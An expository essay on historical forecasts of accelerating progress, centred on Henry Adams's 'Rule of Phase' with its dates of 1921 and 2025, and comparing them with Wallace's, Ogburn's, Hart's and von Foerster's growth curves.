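| | Growth 1840–1900 | Doubling time | Growth 1900–2000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's law | 64-fold | 10 years | 1,024-fold | 10 years |
| World coal output | 16-fold | 15 years | 5-fold | 43 years |
| All fossil fuels | 17-fold | 15 years | 16-fold | 25 years |

More efficient machines could not have closed the gap. If the engines of 1900 wasted 95 per cent of the heat in their fuel, a perfect engine, which physics does not allow, would have been twenty times as efficient. Together with sixteen times as much fuel, that makes a 320-fold increase, less than a third of what the law required. Part of the growth before 1900 had come from reducing waste, which could not continue indefinitely.

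American electricity output did keep to Adams's timetable from 1920 to 1970, doubling about every ten years, but over the next thirty years it grew only about two and a half times. A forecaster who had predicted in 1920 that it would keep doubling at this rate would have looked right for fifty years and then been wrong in the same way as Adams.

Adams mocked two generations who had agreed with the philosopher John Stuart Mill that growth would soon end and society would settle into a stationary state. He took the discovery of radium as proof that "force was inexhaustible". Adams was right that Mill's followers had misjudged when growth would slow, but he had no good reason to think it would never slow.

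### Readers of the *Education*

Adams had a hundred copies of the book printed privately in 1906 or 1907 (the preface to the public edition gives both dates) and sent them to people who might correct him. He considered the book unfinished and would not publish it, but it became well known because he let other authors quote from it. The Massachusetts Historical Society published it in September 1918, six months after his death, and it won a Pulitzer Prize the next year.

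Most readers valued the book as an autobiography. Adams may have thought this a mistake. The editor's preface, which he wrote himself for his friend Henry Cabot Lodge to sign, suggests that he was probably trying only to work in "his favorite theory of history". Some readers did take an interest in the theory. The American journalist Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) began *Faster, Faster*, a chapter of his history of the half-century, with it, and repeated both the claim about coal and the prophecy about the new American. By then the atomic bomb had made the prophecy look less fanciful.

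At the end of the *Education*, Adams imagined returning in 1938, a hundred years after his birth, to a world that "sensitive and timid natures could regard without a shudder". In 1938, Germany annexed Austria and two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus.

### Wallace's list of inventions

Coal measures only one kind of progress, and several writers wanted a measure of inventiveness itself. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, made one of the best-known attempts. Wallace, in *The Wonderful Century* (1898), listed the inventions and discoveries that he considered to be of the first rank. He found 24 in the nineteenth century, including railways, photography, anaesthetics and the conservation of energy. In all earlier history he found 15. Sorted by the dates he gave, his list looks like this:

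| Period | Items on Wallace's list |
|---|---|
| Before 1300 | 3 |
| Fourteenth century | 1 |
| Fifteenth century | 1 |
| Sixteenth century | 0 |
| Seventeenth century | 7 |
| Eighteenth century | 3 |
| Nineteenth century | 24 |

Wallace did not fit a curve to these numbers, and no smooth curve would have fitted them. He remarked that there was no "regular gradation", since the eighteenth century had only about half as many great advances as the seventeenth. He used the list to show that his own century had outdone all earlier ones combined, but he did not forecast a sudden change. The second half of his book covers what he considered the century's failures, including war, poverty, vaccination and the neglect of phrenology.

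The comparison was popular. The Speaker, a London weekly, repeated Wallace's count of thirteen practical inventions against seven, and a Utah newspaper reprinted the full table in *Inventions of the Century*. The Saturday Review was not convinced. On 23 July 1898, its reviewer of *The Wonderful Century* listed achievements that Wallace had left out of the earlier ages, including fire, clothes, houses, ships, the wheel, the cultivation of wheat and the taming of the horse. The first ten additions raised the total for the earlier ages from 15 to 25, one more than the nineteenth century's 24, and the reviewer then named others without counting them.

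The objection is sound, although some of the additions, such as the British Constitution, were jokes. The *Saturday Review* had made the two lists equal in length in one paragraph. Wallace had said that his numbers were "not absolute" and that other people might add or remove items, but he was confident that no competent judge would make the lists equal.

### Forgetting and the choice of unit

Lists like Wallace's favour the present because records of recent work are fuller and old inventions become too familiar to notice. Forgetting can also produce a false exponential curve. Suppose people make 80 important inventions every century, and each century historians forget half of the earlier inventions they still remember. A list made at the end would contain 80 inventions from the last century, 40 from the one before, and then 20, 10 and 5. The number of inventions would appear to double every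 century, although the rate of invention never changed.

A compiler also tends to overrate new ideas that have not yet had time to be disproved. Wallace included the theories that meteorites are the raw material of the universe and that an embryo repeats the evolution of its ancestors, both of which scientists later abandoned. Yet he included nothing from the sixteenth century, when Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets.

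Even with perfect records, a count of inventions depends on what counts as one invention. Wallace counted railways once, though he could have counted the rail, the locomotive and the signal separately. He also counted the barometer and thermometer as one, and did the same with the direct measurement of the speed of light and an experimental proof of the Earth's rotation, because he thought neither of those two quite sufficient alone. He listed twelve theoretical discoveries for the nineteenth century in his text but merged two of them in the final table, so the total is 24 instead of 25.

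These choices do harm mainly when compilers make them differently for different periods. Compilers know recent technology in detail, so they tend to divide it finely, but they may treat thousands of years of stone toolmaking as a single item. Both habits make the curve steeper towards the present.

### Ogburn's compound interest

William Fielding Ogburn, an American sociologist, tried to explain why inventions should accelerate. The Society for the History of Technology's obituary, *William Fielding Ogburn*, describes how he lost his early enthusiasm for eugenics and decided that the main causes of social change are cultural rather than biological. In *Social Change* (1922), he argued that better brains could not have caused the enormous change in tools since the last ice age, because human skulls had hardly changed in that time.

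Ogburn explained the growth of inventions by arguing that they combine things that already exist. The telegraph, for example, combined electricity, coils, batteries and a code. A people with metals, chemicals and steam can make many more new combinations than a people with only stone, skins and wood. Because most useful inventions survive, the stock grows, and a larger stock leads to more inventions. Ogburn compared this to compound interest, which grows exponentially.

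He supported the argument with a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, Darwin and Wallace each thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Such coincidences would be rare if an invention needed a unique genius, but they make sense if the existing culture has already supplied the parts. This evidence shows that inventions depend on earlier ones, but not how fast they multiply.

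His reasoning could support growth faster than compound interest. Ten elements form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a tenfold increase in elements gives 110 times as many pairs. If inventors turned a fixed share of all pairs into inventions every year, the yearly increase would be roughly proportional to the square of the stock, and growth would be hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model of population. But most pairs are useless, and trying them takes time. The argument from combinations gives a good reason to expect acceleration, but it does not show which curve growth would follow.

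Ogburn wrote that any list of inventions by year would make recent years look too productive, because their records are fuller. He therefore turned to the number of patents granted in the United States since about 1840, though he called even these "fragmentary" evidence. Clerks recorded each patent at the time, so the count does not depend on memory. Patents rose from about 460 in 1840 to 12,000 in 1870, and then more slowly to 37,000 in 1920 and 43,000 in 1950. The best record available to Ogburn therefore did not follow a compound-interest curve. The slowdown does not prove that invention was flagging, because changes in patent law and in the habits of companies also affect the total.

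He admitted this about the curve, which he meant only as a standard of comparison. Some inventions drop out of use, and a steam engine leads to far more new devices than an improvement to it does. He therefore thought that progress came in jumps, with a burst of change after each fundamental discovery and then a quieter period. He also warned that a formula fitted to past growth might fail outside the range of the data. He forecast only that, if the past was a guide, people should expect "much more rapid social changes", and he gave no date or end point.

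Ogburn also considered the problem that had troubled Adams, how anyone could absorb so much knowledge. He wondered whether people would need forty or fifty years of education, but thought it more likely that they would specialise more and more narrowly. Specialisation lets a society absorb more knowledge even if each person's mind stays the same. This view doesn't require a jump, but Ogburn expected trouble when laws and customs failed to keep up with machines. He called these delays "cultural lags", an idea close to the gap that Korzybski had described a year earlier. Godin (2013), in *Innovation Without the Word*, credits the concept with leading to the study and forecasting of technology's effects on society.

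Not everyone accepted that culture could have laws of its own. In *The Prediction of Cultural Change*, a paper on two other studies of cultural trends, the psychologists Allport and Hartman described a school of thought that studies culture as more or less independent of human biology and psychology. The question matters for forecasting because, if a trend is only the sum of what many people decide to do, it lasts only as long as they have reasons to go on.

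### Works, elements and stages of evolution

Three writers used counts to argue for acceleration just after the Second World War. The American psychologist Harvey Lehman counted notable contributions to science and the arts by date. His 1947 paper in *Social Forces*, "The Exponential Increase of Man's Cultural Output", reported exponential growth. A common test for such growth is to plot the logarithm of the yearly number. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards and an S-curve flattens out. The test cannot remove the bias towards recent work, because forgetting older work at a steady rate also produces a straight line.

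Lehman's finding does not imply a sudden change, because an exponential curve has no final date. He also did not think that cultural output made a nation safe. In *National Differences in Creativity* (1947), a companion paper on eleven kinds of contribution, Lehman observed that Germany's outstanding recent record had not prevented its downfall. He wanted the American government to include a social science section in the science foundation it was then planning.

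In 1946 the American designer Buckminster Fuller published a chart of the dates at which people had discovered the chemical elements, as evidence that the growth of knowledge was itself speeding up. Elements are a much clearer unit than inventions, because one element can't be counted as several, and chemists have good records of who discovered each one. They knew about 33 elements in 1800 and more than 80 by 1900.

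There are 92 elements up to uranium. Only eight of them remained to be found after 1901, and researchers identified the last in 1945. By the time Fuller drew his chart, the curve for these elements had flattened completely. Researchers have also made 26 heavier elements since 1940, one every few years on average. Fuller's data form an S-curve that is steepest in the nineteenth century. The curve shows how thoroughly chemists had searched, but it is weak evidence about knowledge in general, which has no known limit.

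The French philosopher François Meyer covered a much longer period. His *L'accélération évolutive* (1947) treats biological evolution and human technology as parts of one accelerating process. Whether such an argument implies an end point depends on how quickly the stages get shorter. If each stage lasts half as long as the one before, as successive doublings do in hyperbolic growth, the stages converge on a definite date, even if the writer doesn't name the year.

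If the stages shorten more slowly, there may be no end point. The forecast therefore depends on which stages are chosen, and stages are even harder to define than inventions. Kurzweil's later charts of milestones have the same problem.

### Hart's speed records and weapons

Hornell Hart, a sociologist at Duke University, dealt better with the problem of units by comparing record performances, such as speeds of travel and the ranges of weapons. These can be measured without judging which inventions are important. Some old records may be missing, but they are unlikely to include a speed of 100 miles an hour in the Middle Ages.

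Hornell Hart's papers include "Logistic Social Trends" (1945) and "Technological Acceleration and the Atomic Bomb" (1946), according to Academic Influence. Hart thought that a single technique usually follows an S-curve, but a new technique then takes over and rises higher, so the overall record can keep accelerating. For example, sailing ships, trains and propeller aircraft each reached a limit, while the speed record kept rising. This is also a reply to critics who say that all growth levels off.

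The atomic bomb increased the force of bombs much faster than Adams had predicted when he wrote that they would double in force and number every ten years. The largest conventional bomb of the Second World War had the force of less than ten tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb about 15,000 tons. At Adams's rate, that increase of more than 1,500 times would have taken over a century. Hart, like Ogburn, worried that social institutions would not adapt to such weapons in time. He warned of this danger but did not name a year in which human life would start to follow new rules.

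The weapons soon reached limits too. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb about 3,300 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody has exploded a larger one, because military planners came to prefer smaller and more accurate warheads. Further increases in range stopped mattering at about the same time, because a missile that can fly halfway round the Earth can reach every target on it.

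Speed shows a similar pattern. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, gives the time for a journey round the world as 80 days in Jules Verne's novel, two weeks by aeroplane in 1945 and one hour by satellite. The satellite figure should be about an hour and a half, and gravity prevents it from falling much further, because a much faster satellite would climb into a higher orbit or leave the Earth. The fastest passenger flights have been slower since the supersonic airliner Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

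Hart's method can describe a series of S-curves after they have occurred, but it cannot show that another technique will arrive when the current one stops improving, or where a young curve will level off. The S-curve was nonetheless a standard tool by the end of the 1940s. In *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth*, the economist Spengler (1949) put it first in his survey of theories of social growth.

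Ogburn and Hart came to disagree over which curve best described the growth of American airline traffic. Ogburn had found that an exponential curve fitted the figures for 1930 to 1944 well. Hart added later years and concluded that an S-curve was better. Ogburn might have expected this, because in 1922 he had distinguished the growing stock of inventions from the spread of any single invention, and had cited statistics in which the spread starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

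## Henry Adams's rule of phase and the dates 1921 and 2025

In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909, Henry Adams calculated that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. On a different assumption, he got a date of about 2025. Nobody had measured changes in human thought, so he looked for a law in physics that he could use to calculate the date.

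### Looking for a formula

Adams had been looking for such a law for years. On 29 March 1900 he wrote to his English friend Charles Milnes Gaskell that history had changed direction every thirty years in the nineteenth century, in 1830, 1860 and 1890. But he thought the "terrific energy" of coal, iron and steam had altered the world so much since 1860 that the next term in the series was "not 1920, but infinity".

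Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, quotes the letter and points out that a curve has a "singularity" where it becomes infinite. The word is Burich's, and Adams's remark does not describe such a curve. Equal steps of thirty years lead to 1920, 1950 and 1980, and a turning point at infinity would never come. Adams probably meant that energy was now growing without limit, so the old rhythm could not continue, but he had no formula for the break he sensed.

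That June he asked his friend John Hay, the American Secretary of State, "What's the mathematical formula for the world now?" The Boer War and the Boxer Rebellion in China had made him doubt that the European empires could control the forces they had released. In November, after spending hours beside the dynamos at the Paris Exposition, he told Hay that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up its speed.

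Adams was partly prepared for the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. Hatch shows in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that in 1897 Adams was already comparing German industry with colliding gas molecules and hoping to calculate the "human orbit". He also feared what the calculation might show. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quotes a letter to his brother Brooks in which he predicted that science would wreck humanity and compared people to "monkeys monkeying with a loaded shell".

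### What Gibbs's rule says

Adams took the name of his law from the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, who published the phase rule in the 1870s. In Gibbs's sense, a phase is a part of a system that is uniform throughout, so ice floating in water makes two phases. The rule is

F = C − P + 2,

where C is the number of independent chemical ingredients, P is the number of phases present together at equilibrium, and F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently without making a phase disappear.

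For pure water, C is 1. If all of it is liquid, F is 2, and temperature and pressure can vary separately. If water and steam are present together, F is 1, so fixing the pressure also fixes the temperature. This is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. If ice, water and steam are all present, F is 0, and they can coexist only at 0.01 °C and about 0.6 per cent of normal air pressure.

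Gibbs's rule follows from counting unknowns and equations. Describing the composition of one phase takes C − 1 proportions, because the proportions add up to 1. For P phases that makes P(C − 1) unknowns, and temperature and pressure add two more. At equilibrium no ingredient tends to move from one phase to another, which gives P − 1 equations for each ingredient, or C(P − 1) in all. Subtracting the number of equations from the number of unknowns leaves C − P + 2.

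This count does not include time. The rule describes substances already at equilibrium, such as water that may stay liquid for a minute or a million years, so it cannot be used to predict how long a phase will last.

Adams opens the essay, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919), by admitting that he uses the word differently from Gibbs, whose phase "was not the Phase of History". His grasp of the chemistry was weaker. He wrote that a solution has as many phases as it has independent ingredients, although water has one ingredient and, by his own account, three phases.

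Adams mainly wanted the idea of an abrupt change, like that of water into steam, from the rule of phase. He proposed that thought changes in the same way under three influences. He replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull that nature's powers exert on the human mind, replaced temperature with acceleration, and kept volume. None of the three has a unit when applied to thought, so nobody could measure how close thought was to an abrupt change.

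Even if thought did behave like water, it might change form gradually. At more than about 220 times normal air pressure, water turns from a dense liquid into a thin vapour without boiling, and its density falls smoothly as the temperature rises.

### Comte's stages

The idea that thought has phases came from the French philosopher Auguste Comte. From about 1830 Comte taught that the human mind had passed through three stages, explaining events first by gods, then by abstract principles, and finally by laws based on observation. Critics objected that all three kinds of explanation had always existed side by side. Adams replied that this was no objection, because ice, water and vapour can also exist together.

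Adams kept Comte's succession of stages but set the boundaries between them himself. He counted a new phase only when thought changed direction, not when it merely sped up. He found one clear case between 1500 and 1700, when Galileo, Francis Bacon and Descartes set out to change the way people reasoned. The Church condemned Galileo in 1633, and Adams remarked that both sides agreed at least that thought had taken a new direction.

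Adams considered another boundary around the year 500, when monotheism was replacing the worship of many gods. He decided against it because believers still obeyed an unseen power and had only combined many gods into one. He therefore treated everything from the earliest humans to 1600 as a single Religious Phase. In the Mechanical Phase that followed, educated people explained the world as matter in motion.

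These boundaries matter a great deal because the calculation depends on the length of one phase. A historian who thought farming or writing had changed the direction of thought would get a different series. Adams chose 1600 for defensible reasons, but he did not derive it from physics.

### The comet of 1843

Adams still needed a law for how fast thought moved. In 1904 he had compared humanity's course to a comet's, and he now developed the comparison using the great comet of 1843. For centuries it fell towards the Sun along an almost straight line. At five in the morning on 27 February it began to swerve. At half past ten it passed closest to the Sun, at about 350 miles a second, and by five in the afternoon it was heading back into space. Adams wanted a similar curve for thought, nearly straight for ages and then bending sharply.

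He gave the comet's acceleration as kM/r², where k is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and r is the distance from the Sun's centre. Like a quantity growing hyperbolically, the speed of a body falling straight towards a single point under this law would become infinite at a definite moment. The real comet never reached that moment because it was moving slightly to one side and missed the Sun. The comparison therefore illustrates how a curve heading for infinity can instead turn and slow down.

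Adams raised two objections to the comet comparison. When he laid his curve of thought over the comet's path, humanity had already passed the point closest to the sun and should have begun to slow down. This did not trouble him much, because he thought nobody would notice the slowdown for another fifty years. He was more troubled that the comet gained speed too slowly to match a society whose force, he believed, had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. That claim extends his coal series back by four decades.

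He therefore gave up gravitation for what he called the "electric law of squares", picturing nature as an immense dynamo that draws human thought along. He was mistaken about electricity, because the force between two charges weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. A body falling towards a charge therefore speeds up just as the comet did. Neither law implies that one period of history should be the square of another. Adams also wrote as though squares, inverse squares and geometric progressions were interchangeable, but they describe different curves.

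### The calculation

In the version Adams settled on, the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of its average motion in the phase before. He illustrated this with the values 6, 36 and 1,296, assigning 1,296 to the Mechanical Phase. The next value is 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million, which he treated as practically infinite.

Adams reasoned that if motion is squared from one phase to the next, each phase should last the square root of the number of years the previous one did. He took the Mechanical Phase as 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The preceding Religious Phase would therefore have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years, close to the hundred thousand or more that anthropologists allowed for human thought.

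Working forwards, Adams calculated that the Electric Phase would last √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, and would end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would follow and last √17.5, or about four years. He named it after the ether, which physicists of his day thought filled all space and carried light. This phase would end in 1921, with thought at the limit of its possibilities, an outcome that Adams said "may well be."

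| Phase | Mechanical Phase of 300 years | Mechanical Phase of 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1600–1900 | 1600–2000 |
| Electric | 17.5 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years, to 1921 | about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Young (2001), in *Henry Adams*, finds the square root mysterious and suggests that it probably came from Gibbs. But Gibbs's rule contains no square root, and in his essay Adams attributes the squaring to electricity.

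Adams offered 2025 only to answer an objection a physicist might raise, that the Mechanical Phase was not over and would last another hundred years. He replied that this would make a "negligible" difference to the last term of the series. The term does grow by only a few months, but the final date moves by more than a century.

The date when thought reaches its limit depends almost entirely on when the Mechanical Phase ends. The next two phases, whose lengths are successive square roots, add only about 20 to 25 years to whatever year the forecaster chooses. Adams suggested that a physicist might date the end of the Mechanical Phase to 1870, when the dynamo was coming into use. That phase would then have lasted 270 years and the next two about 16 and 4, so thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

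### Two endings

Adams did not claim to know what would happen when the series ended. Thinking "in terms of Ether" might mean only thinking in pure mathematics and metaphysics, as individuals had often done before. He compared thought to a current that might then spread into an ocean and stop flowing, which would result in "an indefinitely long stationary period" like the one John Stuart Mill had foreseen. In the *Education*, Adams had mocked Mill's followers for expecting such a period, but he now treated it as a real possibility.

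In the other ending Adams described, people might go on to master the molecule, the atom and the electron as completely as they had mastered fire and water. If they gained "control of cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", he wrote, the consequences could be as surprising as the change of a worm into a butterfly.

To explain why nobody could be more specific, he imagined an ape 100,000 years ago trying to foresee its own next phase. The ape knew about fish and birds, so it would have expected to improve by learning to swim and fly, but it could have felt "no conscious wish to become a mathematician". This is the best argument in the essay for a sudden transition, and it does not depend on the square roots. A creature imagines progress as more of the abilities it already knows, so a new kind of ability is likely to surprise it. But the argument cannot show that such a change is coming, or when.

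By 1921 physics had changed deeply, though not in the way the name "Ethereal Phase" implied. Einstein's theory of relativity did not need an ether, and by then many physicists had abandoned the idea. Adams was closer on the general direction of change, since between 1905 and 1927 relativity and quantum mechanics replaced mechanical models with abstract mathematics that most educated people could not follow. But thought did not reach a limit in 1921, and physicists were about to begin one of their most productive decades.

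### Years, months and decades

The rule would have been unsound even if something remarkable had happened in 1921, because its results depend on the unit, as those of Adams's earlier "formula of squares" did. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. The Electric Phase would then last 60 months, which is five years instead of seventeen. The same calculation in other units gives very different dates:

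| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

With consistent units, Adams's rule makes each phase last √(T × u), where T is the length of the previous phase and u is a unit of time. Adams implicitly set u to one year, but there is no reason why the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun should govern the history of ideas.

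The series also never converges on a final date. Repeated square roots of any number above 1 approach 1, so the phases after the Ethereal Phase would last about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years, and later ones almost exactly a year each. Their total length would therefore grow without limit. More than a hundred phases would have passed since 1921.

Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase because he regarded it as the last, although the calculation could have been continued. His choice is doubtful, because earlier in the essay he had listed seven phases of substance: solid, liquid, gas, electricity, ether, space and "hyper-space", by which he meant pure mathematics. If thought also had to pass through space and hyper-space, the series would have run to about the end of 1924.

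A rule in which each phase lasts a fixed fraction of the one before would avoid both faults. If the fraction were a tenth, the phases after 1900 would last 30 years, 3 years, 0.3 years and so on. They would total 33⅓ years, so the sequence would converge in 1933 whatever the unit of time. Adams would still have needed evidence for the fraction, and he knew both the start and end dates of only one phase.

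The rule can also be tested by extending the series backwards to the phase of animal instinct, which the essay places before the Religious Phase. By the rule, this phase should have lasted 90,000 × 90,000 years, or 8.1 billion. Adams believed that geologists could trace the history of consciousness back perhaps a hundred million years, about one-eightieth of that time. The 8.1 billion years is also nearly twice the current estimate of the Earth's age.

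Finally, the rule for speed is inconsistent with the rule for duration. In Adams's example, thought moves 1,296 times as fast in the Electric Phase as in the Mechanical Phase. If it covered the same distance in both, the Electric Phase would last 300/1,296 of a year, or about twelve weeks. For the phase to last seventeen years, thought would have to travel about 75 times as far as in the Mechanical Phase, and Adams gave no reason why it should.

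### A physicist reads the manuscript

Adams wrote the essay as a supplement to the *Education*, and Young reports that the *American Historical Review* refused to publish it. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Guide to the Microfilm Edition* of his papers, the essay's sixty-leaf manuscript is apparently one of two copies handwritten by Adams.

He also seems to have asked an expert for an opinion. When Brooks Adams was preparing the essay for publication in 1919, the historian Worthington Ford told him that Henry had probably sent the manuscript years earlier to Henry Bumstead, a physicist at Yale. The Massachusetts Historical Society lists four letters from Bumstead to Henry Adams between February and September 1910, but does not give their subject.

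Bumstead was very well qualified to read Adams's work. He had studied under Gibbs and then helped to edit Gibbs's scientific papers, as Page (1929) describes in *Biographical Memoir of Henry Andrews Bumstead*. He would have seen at once that the phase rule does not include time as a variable. He may have been more sympathetic about the ether, because Page says the ether was so real to him that he never fully accepted Einstein's point of view.

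Henry had also sent the essay to Brooks, who urged him to publish it. Soon afterwards Henry fell seriously ill. He died in March 1918, after the Electric Phase had ended by his own calculation. Brooks asked Bumstead to read the papers, and the two men discussed them at Quincy, the Adams family home in Massachusetts. Brooks wrote that the visit "entirely relieved" his mind. He had been afraid of distorting Henry's meaning through his own ignorance, so Bumstead was vouching for the text. Brooks did not report Bumstead's opinion of the theory.

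The essay was published in November 1919, two years before the 1921 date. Brooks put it at the end of *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, after a long introduction in which he argued that democracy must end in chaos. Young calls the book's title misleading, and it does not fit this essay, which is hardly about democracy. The prose has not helped the essay find readers either. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, who wrote a modern paraphrase of *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (Adams, 2011), found the original "almost completely unreadable".

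### The letter to history teachers and William James

The same volume contains *A Letter to American Teachers of History*, which Adams had printed privately in 1910 and sent to historians. It rests on a different law, the second law of thermodynamics. Whenever energy does work, some of it spreads out as heat too diffuse to use, so a closed system runs down even though its total energy stays the same. Adams argued that people and their societies must run down too. He joked that a university would have to dismiss any professor who taught American history on this principle.

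The two essays are not easily reconciled. In one, Adams expects thought to keep accelerating for about twelve more years, while in the other he gives "man and beast" up to twenty million years of decline. He could have argued that acceleration and decline are compatible, since a rocket also moves fastest as its fuel runs out, but he did not connect the two timetables.

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, wrote to Adams about the *Letter* in 1910, shortly before his death, in a reply that Young quotes at length. James accepted that the second law might one day bring history to an end, but he argued that the amount of energy people use is a poor measure of the value of what they do with it. A dinosaur's brain may have exchanged as much energy as a human one, but a dinosaur could not write books or describe Chartres Cathedral. The law therefore sets the "terminus" of history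 but does not determine what comes before it. James wrote that, as far as physics was concerned, the second-to-last stage might be the millennium.

James's argument answers the *Letter* well. He could have added that the Earth is not a closed system. It receives energy from the Sun, which has billions of years of fuel left rather than twenty million, so living things and societies can become more complex while the Sun runs down. His argument also weakens the rule of phase. Adams used the growth of horsepower and heat as evidence of how fast thought was moving, but a society can burn ten times as much coal without producing any new ideas.

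James had already attacked the method behind the rule. After reading the *Education*, he told Adams that he did not see history as a curve drawn through points. In an appendix to *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), he described an unnamed friend, clearly Adams, who hoped to define two past epochs exactly and extend the line between them to any future date. James thought this impossible if the future contains genuine novelties. Adams partly agreed, since the ape in his example could not have foreseen mathematics, but he still thought he could calculate when the novelty would arrive.

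### Science, irony or discontinuity

Readers have never agreed on how seriously Adams meant the rule of phase. Burich traces the usual interpretation to William Jordy's *Henry Adams: Scientific Historian* (1952). On this view, Adams wanted a strict law of history because the modern world had disappointed him, and he chose science that proved that world was in decline.

Brooks Adams wrote that his brother Henry loved to startle dinner guests with paradoxes but was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. Brooks was not a neutral witness, because he wanted to use the essays for his own case against democracy. But Henry also offered the manuscript to a scholarly journal and apparently consulted a specialist, which suggests that he was in earnest.

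Treating society as a physical system was also less eccentric then than it seems today. Hatch compares Adams with the inventor Nikola Tesla, who published "The Problem of Increasing Human Energy" in *Century Magazine* in June 1900. Tesla described humanity as a moving mass whose energy equals half its mass times the square of its velocity. He proposed to increase the mass through healthier living and the velocity through education, though he admitted that nobody could yet measure the velocity. Both men turned a comparison with physics into an equation, but Tesla expected progress where Adams expected a crisis.

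Campbell, in *Academic Criticism on Henry Adams*, defends Adams against critics who called his system arbitrary, arguing that Adams carefully followed the implications of the best science of his day. That is a fair defence of Adams's interest in the second law of thermodynamics, which physicists accepted and some had already applied to the fate of the universe. It does not justify his use of square roots, because no physicist had suggested that periods of time follow such a rule.

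Adams sometimes said that he was joking in the *Letter*. He told friends that the fun was that other historians failed to understand it, and admitted that he would not have seen the joke if he had not written it. Young finds this feeble, since a joke that has to be explained even to close friends is not a very good one. Adams also qualified "The Rule of Phase", writing that a historian might guess at the answer "merely for the amusement of guessing" and that a physicist should try other values if Adams's did not fit the facts.

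A reader can also treat the physics as a metaphor. The literary scholar J. C. Levenson advised readers to forget the chemistry and keep the analogy. Young largely agrees, calling much of the essay "manifestly nonsense" if taken literally but finding it plausible that historical periods are getting shorter. This reading makes the essay easier to defend, but it gives up the dates 1921 and 2025, which depend on the square roots. The remaining argument is close to what Adams had already said in the *Education*.

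Burich rejected the usual interpretation in articles from 1987 to 1991. He argued that Adams used the new physics to show that history is undetermined. In this reading, history consists of breaks that nobody can prevent or reverse, and what follows a break does not depend on what came before. Burich argued that Adams welcomed this because he sympathised with the forces upsetting the old order and hoped for a new way of thinking.

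This account fits the 1900 letter and the ape well but is hard to reconcile with the calculation. If the future did not depend on the past, nobody could work out the length of the Electric Phase from the length of the Mechanical one. Adams apparently believed that the timing of the breaks followed a law, but that the kind of thinking after each break could not be known. Jordy's interpretation explains the dates, and Burich's explains why Adams allowed two very different endings.

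## How the later singularity forecasts compare

Henry Adams had a formula for dating a sudden transition but almost no data to put into it. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that it went to infinity in November 2026. Later forecasters extrapolated computing power or the spacing of historical milestones, and some relied on the idea of machines that redesign themselves. Their reasoning can be compared with that of the early writers by looking at what each measured, which curve they fitted, what they thought drove the change and how they got a date.

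### The population formula of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had come from Austria, was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors started from the usual model of animal populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. Crowding makes the flies compete, growth per fly falls, and the population follows an S-curve. The authors suggested that human beings are different because they communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, so growth per person might rise with numbers. If N is the population and a₀ and k are constants, their assumption gives

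dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

This is Sandberg's growth equation with φ equal to 1 + 1/k, and growth is hyperbolic for any positive k. The authors fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that k was 0.99 and that

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

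The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but it had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the data could not single out a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper also calculates that Charlemagne, using the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. It fitted two thousand years well but gave absurd results both before and after that period.

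### How the fit failed

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the final date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. But *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 1970, and *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* dates it to the mid-1960s.

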